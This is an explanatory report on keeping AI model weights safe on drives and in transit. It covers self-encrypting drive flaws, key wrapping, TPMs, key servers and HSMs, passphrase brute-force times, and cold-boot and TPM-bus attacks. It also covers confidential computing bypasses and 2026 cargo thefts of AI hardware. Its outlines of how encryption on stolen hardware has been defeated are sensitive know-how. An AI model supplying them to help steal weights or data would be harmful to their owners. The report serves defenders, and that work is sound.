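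Encrypting the drive or the volume doesn't protect a file once someone copies it elsewhere. The operating system decrypts the weights as it reads them, so a researcher who copies the file to a memory stick gets a readable copy. Encrypting the file itself protects the copy on the stick, as well as any backup of the encrypted file, but the file then has to be decrypted for use. If the loading software first writes a decrypted version to the local drive at 5 GB per second and then reads it back at 7 GB per second, this adds about 11 minutes for 2 TB. It also leaves an unencrypted copy on an inference server, where a thief might find it. Software that decrypts straight into memory avoids both problems.

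The operating system can also write copies of the weights or the data key to the system disk. When a server runs short of memory, it may move some of the memory's contents to a swap area on that disk, and when it crashes, it may save the whole memory there for engineers to examine. The system disk therefore needs encryption as well as the volume that holds the weight files.

Cloud storage services usually encrypt files on their own servers, which protects the weights if someone steals a drive from the provider. But the service decrypts the weights for any account with permission to download them, and the downloaded copy is readable on the customer's drive unless the customer encrypts it again.

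A developer can combine the layers, for instance by running operating-system encryption on a self-encrypting drive. If the two use unrelated keys, a fault in the drive's encryption doesn't expose the weights. Compared with using the self-encrypting drive alone, this adds only the processor time of the software layer. That seems worthwhile for drives that hold frontier weights, mainly because outsiders can rarely inspect what a drive's controller does.

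### Self-encrypting drives that open for anyone

A self-encrypting drive leaves the factory with a data key, and its controller encrypts everything written to it. If nobody sets a password, the controller also decrypts everything for anyone who turns the drive on, so a thief can read all the data by plugging it in. A purchase order for "AES-256 self-encrypting drives" is therefore not evidence that the weights are protected, because the drives may have no password set.

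When the owner sets a password, a properly designed drive uses it to wrap the data key. It doesn't have to re-encrypt anything, so the protection covers the existing data within seconds. (Destroying the data key makes all of it unreadable just as quickly, which is the basis of cryptographic erase.)

Some password-protected drives could be read without the password. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) analyzed the firmware of seven consumer models from Crucial and Samsung. On the Crucial MX100 and MX200, the data key did not depend on the password. The controller checked the password against a stored record, but it could have used the key without that check. The researchers connected to a debugging port and changed the check in the controller's memory, after which the drive accepted any password. The newer MX300 had a master password that consisted of zeros. Samsung's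 840 EVO encrypted its data key correctly, but the drive could still contain an earlier, unprotected copy, because flash drives write changes to new cells and erase the old ones later.

These faults also affected people who had never chosen hardware encryption. At the time, BitLocker used the drive's own encryption by default if the drive supported it, so a Windows user who had turned on BitLocker might have had no other protection. Microsoft reversed this default in September 2019, but only for newly encrypted drives. Crucial issued new firmware. Samsung did so for its portable drives and advised owners of its other drives to use software encryption.

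The seven models went on sale between 2013 and 2017, and none was made for data centres, so the study can't show how common such faults are in the drives that hold weights today. But a drive with this kind of flaw passes every test an ordinary user can perform, because it asks for a password, rejects wrong ones and reveals no data while locked. Several cloud and drive companies have since worked through the Open Compute Project on an open design called L.O.C.K., which keeps the data keys out of reach of a drive's firmware. Outsiders can inspect the design, but a buyer still has to ask whether a given drive includes it.

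### Quantum computers and the wrapped key

A thief can keep an encrypted drive for years in the hope of better ways to break the encryption. People most often mention quantum computers, which would weaken the drive's cipher far less than the older methods sometimes used to encrypt the data key.

A quantum computer could attack AES with Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among N in roughly √N steps. This would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, and the search for a 128-bit key from 2^128 to about 2^64. More precisely, the 128-bit search would need about 1.4 × 10^19 steps, one after another, each involving a complete AES calculation. Even at a million steps a second, which is very optimistic, it would take about 460,000 years. A million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner, after 460 years. The same million computers would need about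 10^22 years for a 256-bit key.

New mathematics could in principle lead to a faster attack on AES. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, thinks this is unlikely because AES scrambles bits repeatedly and has little mathematical structure to exploit. Cook reports that few people believe either quantum computers or mathematical breakthroughs threaten it. This impression of expert opinion doesn't prove that AES is secure, but no published result contradicts it.

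Public-key cryptography has much more structure. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The two established forms, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly with another method, Shor's algorithm. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in a 2022 release that such a machine could break the public-key systems in use. The estimated date has since moved closer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that work by Google and the company Oratomic had led Cloudflare to bring forward its own plans, and that some projections put the first capable machine as early as the end of the decade.

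Some systems encrypt the data with AES-256 and then wrap the data key with RSA. If the wrapped key is in the drive's header, a thief could keep the drive until a quantum computer can break RSA, then recover the data key and decrypt the weights. AES-256 wouldn't prevent this, because the thief would have the key. A system that wraps the data key with AES doesn't have this weakness. A weak wrapping method also doesn't help the thief if the wrapped key was never on the drive and the thief can't obtain it elsewhere.

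An owner can replace the wrapping in seconds without re-encrypting the weights, but only on drives the owner still has. A thief keeps the old wrapped key. How much this matters depends on how long the weights are worth stealing. A commercial model from 2026 will probably be far out of date by the time anyone can break RSA, but a model withheld because it was too good at hacking may still be dangerous.

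### What the companies said in December 2026

The subject drew public attention in early December 2026. On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that an AI model had secretly broken encryption, Anthropic published four theoretical papers based on work by an unreleased version of its model Claude. The papers concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Newer public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers are based on them. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, noted that the rumours' claims about RSA were false.

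Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to the newer methods. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and called the threat "significant", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Late that evening OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle issued a joint statement.

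ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) printed the companies' two-sentence statement in full. The companies "strongly support" the US government's guidance that organisations should adopt the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and speed up the move "as soon as possible". They also say that they are working to help organisations and governments do this across the internet. The statement sets no deadline, doesn't mention AI, AES, RSA or stored data, and doesn't claim that anyone has broken a cipher.

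Others made stronger claims. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been "briefed on something" and could not give the details. Asked what was affected, he said people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*. The same article suggests that AI might undermine "256-bit encryption standards", but that phrase appears in neither the companies' statement nor the passages the article quotes from the government. The phrase is easy to misread because elliptic-curve keys are often 256 bits long but have nothing else in common with a 256-bit AES key.

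The government was not consistent either. In a second statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Reuters, in iTnews' *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm*, could not reconcile this with the NSA's other announcement, and reported that some cryptographers suspected an undisclosed discovery. They may be right, but nobody has published one. Without a description of the flaw, an owner of drives can only act on Prince's hint and replace RSA and elliptic curves first.

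ML-KEM, the replacement that NIST recommends for exchanging or wrapping keys, is one of the two standards that Anthropic's new attack targets. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains why this is not yet a reason to avoid ML-KEM. The attack has an advantage only on lattices built from algebraic structures of extremely large degree, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. At those sizes it is slower than existing methods, which already have no realistic chance of breaking the standards. However, Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in this family of lattices.

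The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, also examined the papers. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* quotes its view that delay would prolong reliance on systems that a quantum computer could break "with far fewer quantum resources than this new attack requires". Replacing RSA with ML-KEM to wrap a data key is therefore an improvement even if someone later finds a weakness in ML-KEM. Wrapping the data key with a 256-bit AES key avoids the argument, and drives in a developer's own data centre often don't need a public-key method because the same organisation locks and unlocks the data.

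According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA also instructs operators to prioritize firmware signatures that resist quantum computers, because these can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A self-encrypting drive accepts new firmware only with the maker's signature, commonly RSA or elliptic-curve. Someone able to forge that signature could install firmware that ignores the password. This would expose the data on a drive built like the MX100, but not on a well-designed drive, where the controller can't unwrap the data key without the password.

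### Checking that a drive is encrypted

The settings screen is the natural place to start, but a drive it lists as "encrypted" may not be protected. BitLocker has a suspended state, intended for maintenance, in which the data stays encrypted but a usable key sits unprotected on the same drive, so it matters whether protection is on. For a self-encrypting drive, management software can show whether locking is enabled, since a drive can support locking without having it turned on.

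A better test is to try reading the drive as a thief would. The tester shuts down the server, removes a drive and connects it to a computer that has never held its key. If the drive is self-encrypting, reads should fail or return nothing useful. With software encryption, the computer can read the raw sectors, but they should look random everywhere except the header and unused space. The tester can search them for the plain-text headers of safetensors files and for the BF16 pattern. Because compressed data also looks random, it helps to save a large file of repeated, recognisable text on the drive beforehand and search for that too.

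Reading a whole drive takes hours, but a sample is usually enough. If a share f of the drive is unencrypted, the chance that n randomly chosen sectors all miss it is

(1 − f)^n

If 1% of a drive is unencrypted, the chance that 1,000 samples all miss it is about 0.00004. If only 0.1% is unencrypted, that chance rises to 37%, and the tester needs 10,000 samples to be as confident as before. Reading that many takes under two minutes on a hard disk. But 0.1% of a 15 TB drive is 15 GB, enough to hold a small model, so sampling should supplement a direct search of the places where weights used to be.

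Data written before encryption was turned on is the hardest to check. BitLocker can encrypt only the used space, which is faster but leaves the remains of deleted files readable. Cloud storage can have a similar gap. Amazon's S3 began encrypting all new objects automatically in January 2023 but left existing objects unchanged. On a hard disk, encrypting the entire volume overwrites the old data, except in a few damaged sectors that the disk has stopped using. On a flash drive, the old data may survive because the drive writes the encrypted version to new cells. The old cells can keep the unencrypted weights for some time, and an ordinary read test can't reach them.

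The list should therefore record when encryption began on each drive and when weights first arrived. If encryption came first, these leftovers are encrypted too. If the weights came first and software did the encrypting, the list should show a flash drive as readable until the owner has sanitised it. A self-encrypting drive is an exception because it has always encrypted the data it writes to its chips, so a password set later also protects earlier data. However, the password doesn't protect that data if the drive has kept an older, unprotected copy of its data key. Samsung's 840 EVO could keep such a copy, and a reading test won't detect one.

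## Keeping the keys away from the drives

A server needs its data key every time it starts, so the simplest arrangement is to save the key in a file on the system disk. A thief who takes the whole server then gets the key too. The usual solution is to encrypt the data key with a second key, called the wrapping key, and keep that one in a separate system.

### How wrapping works

Each drive, or each file, gets its own data key, so a thief who somehow learns one key can read only one drive. Setting up a drive takes four steps:

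1. The server generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt everything it writes to the drive.
2. It sends the data key over an encrypted connection to a key management system, the service that holds the wrapping keys.
3. The service encrypts the data key with a wrapping key and sends back the result, called the wrapped key.
4. The server stores the wrapped key in the drive's header and keeps the readable data key only in working memory.

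AES Key Wrap, a common method for step 3, adds eight bytes to the key so that unwrapping it with the wrong wrapping key produces an error. AES-XTS with two 256-bit keys needs 64 bytes of key, so the wrapped key takes up 72 bytes.

After a restart, the server's memory no longer holds the data key. The server reads the wrapped key from the header and sends it to the key management system, along with proof of its identity. The system can also check whether the request comes from the right network and whether anyone has reported the drive missing. If the checks pass, the system unwraps the data key and sends it back.

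Owners replace, or rotate, keys from time to time in case someone has secretly copied one. Replacing a wrapping key is quick because the service only has to unwrap each data key and wrap it again with the new key. The owner then has to destroy the old wrapping key, since it can still unwrap the data key in any copy of the old header. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't stop anyone who already has the data key, because the data key stays the same. Replacing the data key means encrypting the whole drive again. A 30 TB hard disk that reads and writes 250 MB per second needs about 33 hours to read everything and another 33 to write it back.

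When someone reports a drive stolen, the operator can tell the key service to stop unwrapping that drive's data key. This takes seconds, and the operator can reverse it if the drive is found. Destroying the wrapping key is permanent, and if 2,000 drives share that key, the other 1,999 also become unreadable unless the operator has already wrapped their data keys under a new one. Amazon's key service also delays deletion by 7 to 30 days to protect against mistakes, so blocking the stolen drive's data key is the more important step on the first day.

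Blocking the key only helps if the thief hasn't already obtained it. If stolen servers could reach the key service, a delay like the one Chicago customers complained of would leave it answering their requests for days.

### Four ways to unlock a drive

The wrapping key can come from a passphrase, a security chip in the server, a key server elsewhere on the site, or a hardware security module. These options differ mainly in what happens when a thief takes the whole server.

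| Source of the wrapping key | Thief has one drive | Thief has the whole server, switched off | Restarts unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passphrase typed at start-up | A wrapped key, open to unlimited guessing | The same, plus any passphrase saved on the system disk | No |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Nothing usable | A machine that unlocks its own drives | Yes |
| Key server on the site's network | Nothing usable | Nothing usable, if the thief can't reach the key server | Yes |
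| Hardware security module (HSM) behind a key server | Nothing usable | The same, and stealing the key server as well doesn't reveal the wrapping keys | Yes |

A passphrase needs no extra equipment, but someone has to type it at every restart. This is reasonable for a researcher's workstation but impractical for 500 inference servers. Staff who get tired of typing it may save it in a file on the system disk, where anyone who steals the server can find it.

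A TPM is a chip that releases a key only if the computer has started with approved software. Before each program in the start-up sequence runs, the previous one calculates a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes) and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM updates a stored value:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the hash)

Software can't set this value directly. The only practical way to reach the approved value is to run the approved programs in the approved order. A thief who moves the drive to another computer has no access to the chip, and one who starts the stolen server from a memory stick produces the wrong value. But if the thief just turns the server on, the value is correct, and the server unlocks its drives and waits at a login screen with the data key in memory.

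The owner can prevent this by requiring a PIN as well. Even a short PIN works because the TPM limits the number of guesses. Windows, for example, sets it to lock after 32 wrong attempts and then allow one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all million six-digit PINs would take 19 years. Without the TPM, an attacker making 10,000 guesses a second could try them all in 100 seconds. But somebody has to type the PIN, so the server can no longer restart by itself.

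A key server on the site's network allows unattended restarts without putting everything the thief needs in one machine. Tang, a free key server often used with Linux encryption, does this without ever receiving the wrapping key. It relies on elliptic-curve arithmetic, in which multiplying a fixed point G by a secret number is easy but finding the number from the result is infeasible for today's computers. The key server has a secret number s and publishes S = sG. To set up a drive, the storage server picks a random number c and calculates

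K = cS and C = cG

It uses K to wrap the data key, stores C on the drive, and erases both c and K. At the next start it picks a new random number e and sends the key server X = C + eG. The key server returns Y = sX, from which the storage server recovers K:

Y − eS = sC + seG − esG = scG = cS = K

A thief with the drive has C and S, but can't get K without s or c. But Tang doesn't authenticate the machines that contact it. Any machine that can reach Tang can unlock a stolen drive attached to it, so Tang must not be reachable from the internet. Tang also can't block one stolen drive, so the operator has to move every remaining drive to a new s and then destroy the old s. A key management system that identifies each server avoids this, but the server then has to store a credential, and a thief who takes the system disk may get that too.

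Tang also has the usual weakness of elliptic-curve methods. A large quantum computer could calculate c from the C on a stolen drive.

A key server in the same room as the drives protects against the theft of one server but not against thieves who empty the room. A hardware security module (HSM) reduces this risk. It generates the wrapping keys internally, wraps and unwraps the data keys itself, and is built to erase its keys if someone opens it. An intruder who takes over the key server's software can request unwrapped data keys while the intrusion lasts, but can't copy the wrapping keys and use them elsewhere to unlock drives stolen later.

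The data key still has to leave the HSM because the storage server needs it to read the drive. RAND recommends research and development on devices similar to HSMs with an interface specialised for machine learning. Such a device could presumably hold the weights themselves and return only the model's answers.

These methods can be combined so that a server needs both its own TPM and a response from the key server to unlock its drives. A thief who steals the whole server then can't unlock them by turning it on elsewhere, and an intruder on the site's network can't use the key server to unlock a drive removed from its machine. For servers that hold frontier weights and must restart unattended, this combination, with the wrapping keys in an HSM in another building, seems to be the best of the arrangements described here.

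### How long a passphrase lasts

The time a thief needs to try every possible passphrase is

time = 2^b ÷ r

where b is the number of bits of randomness in the passphrase and r is the number of guesses per second. A passphrase with 40 bits has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. That is slightly more than three words picked at random from a list of 7,776. At 10,000 guesses a second, trying them all takes 110 million seconds, or about 3.5 years. A thousand such machines need 1.3 days.

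The calculation that slows each guess is a key-derivation function, which turns the passphrase into a key. The owner runs it once at each startup, but the thief has to run it for every guess. The table's last column shows the effect of a slower function that would cut each machine from 10,000 guesses a second to 10.

| Secret | One machine, 10,000 guesses a second | A thousand machines | A thousand machines, slower function |
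|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit passphrase | 3.5 years | 1.3 days | 3.5 years |
| Five random words (65 bits) | 90 million years | 90,000 years | 90 million years |
| Random 128-bit key | 10^27 years | 10^24 years | 10^27 years |

A key-derivation function that makes each guess a thousand times slower strengthens a passphrase by about ten bits. One more random word adds nearly 13, and the owner can add it without buying anything or waiting longer at start-up. With a random 128-bit key, the function makes no practical difference because nobody could try all the keys. The main advantage of a TPM, a key server or an HSM over a passphrase is that they can all use random keys that no person has to remember.

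The function's memory use matters as well as its speed. PBKDF2, an older function, repeats a simple calculation many times and uses almost no memory, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of guesses at once. Argon2, the default in the current version of LUKS, can require as much as a gigabyte of memory for each guess. An accelerator chip with 80 gigabytes could then work on at most 80 guesses at a time.

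These figures apply only if a computer or dice picked the passphrase at random. People pick much weaker ones. A long song lyric may seem to have 100 bits of entropy, but a thief who tries lyrics and leaked passwords first will guess it quickly.

### The Flock camera

Encryption does not protect the data on a stolen device if the thief can recover the key from it, as a roadside theft showed in September 2026. A group calling itself stegan0gram took down a Flock Safety camera, which photographs passing vehicles for the police, and copied almost everything stored on it. Flock had described the camera as protected by on-device encryption, but Cox (2026) reports in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* that the hackers recovered a key from the device that unlocked videos of thousands of vehicle detections.

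The stolen Flock camera's encryption key was in an unencrypted part of its storage labelled "media", according to Constantin (2026) in *Why just destroy them*. The hackers found 27,321 readable video clips, each one or two seconds long, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Some accounts say they also extracted 1.6 million images, but TechSpot reports that this is the number the camera had generated, according to its logs. It is less clear how many still images the key unlocked.

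Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. Android devices often tie such storage to a secret inside the processor, which may explain why a copy of the stored data was not enough to decrypt it. If so, the camera protected some data well and some badly, and the hackers could read only the data whose key was stored next to it.

Flock had previously said that its devices did not store decryption keys, according to TechRadar's *Hackers find huge security flaw in Flock’s surveillance cameras*. When the researcher Jon Gaines reported flaws in 2025, Flock acknowledged them but said that exploiting them required physical access and that images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload. The 2026 findings appear to contradict its statements about keys and images. The need for physical access was a poor defence in any case, since the camera hung over a public road.

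Flock responded to the new findings by saying that removing a camera is illegal, that it had received no report through its disclosure process, and that it did not "have enough detail to assess the claims being made" (quoted in Blaze Media, *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera*, 2026). Flock did not say whether the key had been on the camera.

An inference server, like a camera, has to restart after a power cut with nobody there to type a passphrase. If an engineer makes this possible by putting a key file on the server's system disk, the server has the same weakness as the camera, because anyone who steals the whole machine gets the key along with the encrypted data. An encryption report would not show the problem, since the volume with the weights is encrypted. To find it, someone has to take the server off the network, start it and check whether it can still open the weights.

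### Stolen password vaults

Password managers are a useful comparison because they store customers' data in encrypted files (vaults), each protected by a master password. A thief who copies the vaults is in the same position as one who steals a drive locked by a passphrase.

An intruder got into LastPass in 2022 through a flaw in media software on an engineer's personal computer. RAND notes that a fix had been available for more than two years. LastPass explained in 2023 that the intruder recorded the engineer's master password as the engineer typed it, then used it to reach the keys for backups of customers' vaults. Only four engineers had access to those keys. LastPass had kept the keys apart from the backups, but the intruder was able to reach both through one engineer's home computer.

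The customers' master passwords still protected the contents of the vaults. Criminals later decrypted some of the vaults and stole cryptocurrency, though it is not known how, according to TechRadar's *pCloud admits recent breach saw hackers gain access to encrypted password vaults* (2026). They most likely guessed the master passwords. LastPass used PBKDF2, with 100,100 repetitions by default at the time, but some older accounts, whose owners had probably never looked at the setting, still had 5,000 or fewer. A thief could test passwords for those accounts at least 20 times faster, which is equivalent to making each password a little more than four bits weaker.

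On 27 November 2026 intruders broke into another password manager, pCloud Pass. The company first told customers "Your data has not been compromised", and mentioned only exposed email addresses and login attempts. In a later email it admitted that the attackers could also see an encrypted copy of customers' vaults, according to Help Net Security's *pCloud Pass breach reached deeper than first disclosed* (2026). The company said that "with the decryption means available today" nobody could read this copy without the master password, which it said it never receives or stores.

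That is a fair description of a vault with a strong master password, but the company can't know which customers have one. Clubic's *Cyberattaque contre pCloud Pass* points out that a thief with a copy of a vault can guess passwords without limit and without two-factor authentication, because those protections belong to the login page, which the thief no longer needs. pCloud told customers to change a master password that they had also used elsewhere, since a leak from another service could reveal it. The new password protects their current account but, as Clubic explains, not a copy that has already been stolen, which still opens with the old one.

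A stolen drive still opens with the passphrase in use on the day of the theft. The owner needs to know how random that passphrase was, which key derivation function the drive used, and whether anyone had used the same passphrase elsewhere. If nobody knows, the owner can't call the drive unreadable.

### Keys read from memory or from a TPM

Keeping the wrapping key away from the drives doesn't help if the thief can read the data key from the server's memory. Halderman and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2008 with the cold boot attack. They found that memory chips cooled to about −50 °C kept more than 99% of their contents after ten minutes without power. Encryption software also stores values calculated from the key, and the researchers used these to correct the few bits that were wrong. They recovered keys from the disk encryption built into Windows, Mac and Linux computers.

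If BitLocker used a TPM without a PIN, the attack worked even on a computer that was off when the thief took it. The thief only had to turn it on, because the computer then loaded the key into memory automatically.

Server processors from Intel and AMD can now encrypt everything they write to memory, with a key that never leaves the processor and changes at each start. Frozen memory from such a server contains only scrambled data. This feature is often optional, so the owner has to check that it is on in the server's settings. Many computers also wipe their memory when they start after an improper shutdown, but that doesn't help if the thief moves the memory modules to another machine.

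An attacker can also intercept the key as it travels from the TPM to the processor. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key passes over wires on the main board, and on many computers it is unencrypted. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing read a BitLocker key this way from an older laptop in 43 seconds, with equipment that cost less than ten dollars. RAND's view that attacks on tamper-resistant hardware mostly require a large organisation therefore doesn't hold for every TPM.

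Encrypting the connection between the TPM and the processor stops a thief from reading secrets off the wires, if both the hardware and the software support it. Some processors have a built-in TPM with no exposed wires, but in 2023 researchers in Berlin extracted secrets from AMD's version after a few hours with the machine. A PIN or a key server also protects against reading the wires, because what the TPM releases is then not enough to open the drive. The owner of a server with neither a PIN nor a key server should assume that a skilled thief who takes the whole machine can get the data key.

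### Servers that are running

In all of these arrangements, a server still has the data key while using it, which is why RAND warns that encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker with physical access.

People disagree about how well the cloud data centres that hold Anthropic's weights would withstand such an attacker. Those who trust them point to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that no employee can access customers' data on a server. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in this claim. Sceptics reply that these controls restrict what staff can do through the system, but someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it has other ways to reach the data. They think a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack could obtain decrypted weights while the rack was using them. They also note that Anthropic itself has published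 a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical tampering.

Both sides could be right, since a system may resist its own administrators and still fail against someone with probes and a few hours to use them. But neither side cites a test on a rack of this kind. The dispute matters less for burglary, because thieves who unplug the rack to take it also disconnect it from the key server.

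Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps a program's data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so neither the operating system nor the cloud company's staff can read it. The processor also signs a statement of what software it is running. A key server can check this statement and release the data key only to an approved program on a genuine chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but RAND called it "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024.

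Confidential computing has since spread to more hardware, including Nvidia's accelerators, but researchers have also found ways around it. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption in the Intel and AMD chips the researchers studied always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, a weakness that AES-XTS also has on drives. By watching for repeated values, they recovered the keys that the processors use to sign their statements. An attacker with those keys could imitate an approved server and ask the key server for the data key. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the feature's scope. Confidential computing therefore protects best against dishonest administrators and network intruders, and a key server should still check where a request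 comes from.

### Losing the keys

Confining a key more carefully also makes it easier to lose. If the only copy of a wrapping key was in a hardware security module (HSM) that burned or erased itself, the owner can't read any drive that depended on that key, and neither can a thief. For a finished model, that could mean paying for the whole training run again.

Less dramatic failures can have the same effect for hours or days. Suppose the key server's own disk is encrypted with a key stored on another machine, and that machine needs the key server to start. Nobody notices this while at least one of them is running, but if a power cut stops both, neither will start. Owners can find such loops by shutting everything down and restarting it in a planned test.

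The standard protection against permanent loss is escrow, which means leaving a copy of the key with a separate keeper. Every full copy is also something to steal, so many organisations split the key with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. A small example shows how it works. The secret is the number 5, and the owner wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 8, and uses it as the slope of a line:

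f(x) = 5 + 8x (mod 11)

"Mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three people receive f(1) = 2, f(2) = 10 and f(3) = 7. Two points determine a line, so the first two people can calculate the slope, 10 − 2 = 8, and then the secret, 2 − 8 = −6, which is 5 mod 11. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits that person's share, so all 11 remain equally likely. Real keys need much larger numbers, and requiring three people takes a curve with an x² term instead of a line.

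Suppose that each copy or share has a 5% chance of getting lost and a 5% chance of reaching a thief.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Two full copies | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

A second full copy of the key makes loss much less likely but nearly doubles the chance of theft, while splitting the key into shares reduces both risks. This calculation assumes that losses and thefts are independent. Five shares in one safe are no better than one copy, and if the safe is beside the servers, a burglar who reaches the drives can also reach the key.

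When three people combine their shares, the complete key exists briefly on the device they use. An ordinary laptop is a bad choice because malicious software on it could copy the key. Many HSMs instead accept the shares on separate smart cards and rebuild the key internally.

Requiring several people to approve sensitive actions also protects keys in daily use, and RAND includes this multiparty authorisation from SL3 upwards. It would be impractical for every restart, but an owner can reserve it for restoring a key from escrow, exporting a key, or giving a new machine permission to unwrap data keys. Key deletion needs it too, because an employee with a grudge can destroy a model without touching a drive by deleting the wrapping key. Requiring two people to approve a deletion makes this harder to do alone.

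RAND's benchmark for SL5 rules out any system for recovering a lost key, since the strongest attackers could use it too. An owner who adopts this rule has to protect against loss by keeping another copy of the weights, encrypted under a different key and stored in a different place. That copy needs its own guards, key server and entry in the list of drives.

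## Moving drives between sites

A drive in a truck or a parcel is in the hands of people its owner may never have met. Often it doesn't have to travel, because a network can deliver a model sooner. The transfer time in seconds is the number of bytes times eight, divided by the speed of the link in bits per second. For 2 TB of weights and a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), this gives

2 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

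| Data | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Full training checkpoint, 14 TB | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Archive of 100 checkpoints, 1,400 TB | 130 days | 13 days | 31 hours |

Real links run somewhat below their rated speed. At 80% of the rated speed, a 10 Gbit/s link would transfer the 2 TB in 33 minutes. Shipping the data on a hard disk means copying it twice. At 250 MB per second, writing 2 TB to the disk takes over two hours, and reading it back at the other end takes about as long, so the copying alone takes ten times as long as a network transfer at the full rated speed. If a shipment takes two days from door to door, the link could move 216 TB in the same time at that speed.

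Some owners restrict outgoing traffic so that an intruder can't send out the weights unnoticed. At 100 megabits per second, sending 2 TB takes 44 hours. Opening a faster encrypted link for an afternoon, with someone monitoring it, is usually less trouble than arranging a secure shipment.

Companies still ship drives when a site has no outside connection or when the data runs to thousands of terabytes. They also move drives inside servers when they change data centres or send a faulty machine away for repair. These server moves are the easiest to get wrong, because the people who arrange them think of the job as moving equipment and may not know that the equipment holds weights.

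### The cargo thefts of 2026

Thieves in the United States and Canada stole fewer loads in 2026 than in 2025, but the loads were worth more. Verisk's CargoNet business counts thefts of all kinds of freight, including server racks. The first-quarter figures below come from Rogelberg's *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (2026), the second-quarter figures from Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Verisk and Land Line's *Don’t be a turkey*.

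| 2026 | Incidents | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 767 | $132 million |
| April to June | 677 | $304.6 million |
| July to September | 547 | $230.1 million |

The loss estimates are rough. Land Line's nine-month total of $718.9 million is $52 million more than the sum of the three quarters. Land Line also reports that third-quarter losses rose 39% from the second quarter, although the table shows a fall. Revisions to earlier quarters may explain some of these discrepancies. The overall direction is clearer. Over the nine months, thefts fell by 25% and the average value of a stolen load rose by 72%, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026).

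Hatzis's *AI cargo thefts top $150 million from June 2025 to June 2026* reports that Overhaul, a freight-monitoring firm, put thefts of AI equipment at more than $150 million over that period. Overhaul also claims that thefts of more than $30 million happen weekly, according to Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses*. Both can't be right, since a $30 million theft every week would come to over $1.5 billion a year. NBC News reported more than $100 million in stolen data-centre equipment since June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* cautions that thefts of AI equipment are still a small share of all cargo theft, and may have increased only because more of this equipment is on the road.

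TechSpot's summary of WIRED's investigation describes two thefts in California in which the trucks were travelling with private escort cars. In one, a driver hit the escort from behind and fled, and in the other, a car spun the escort around with a manoeuvre that police use to end chases. Both trucks kept going and disappeared. WIRED's source was Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now consults on freight security. He had learned of the thefts from law enforcement, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026). WIRED could not independently confirm the thefts, though two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks. All three suspect that the truck drivers were involved.

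NBC, citing Pachuca, also described two thefts in which escorts were rammed. One truck was carrying $13 million of server equipment to Georgia, and the other about $10 million of rack components to Texas. WIRED reported that both trucks were heading for Southern California, but the two outlets are probably describing the same thefts, since a truck going from Silicon Valley to Georgia or Texas may well pass through Southern California. According to NBC, a tracking application was monitoring the Texas load, but someone had apparently faked the coordinates.

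Overhaul found deception in 92% of thefts of expensive technology. Typically, the thieves trick a trucking company's staff into giving up the password to an email account, then use the account to book a load in the company's name. Others buy the federal registration number of an established carrier. Techstrong.it, citing the Washington Post, describes a man who posed as the assigned driver at a shipping company in Salt Lake City and left with 40 server racks and more than 100,000 memory modules, worth about $31 million. The authorities found the trailer abandoned days later. Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* describes thieves who use convincing paperwork to hire real truckers, who don't know the goods they are hauling are stolen.

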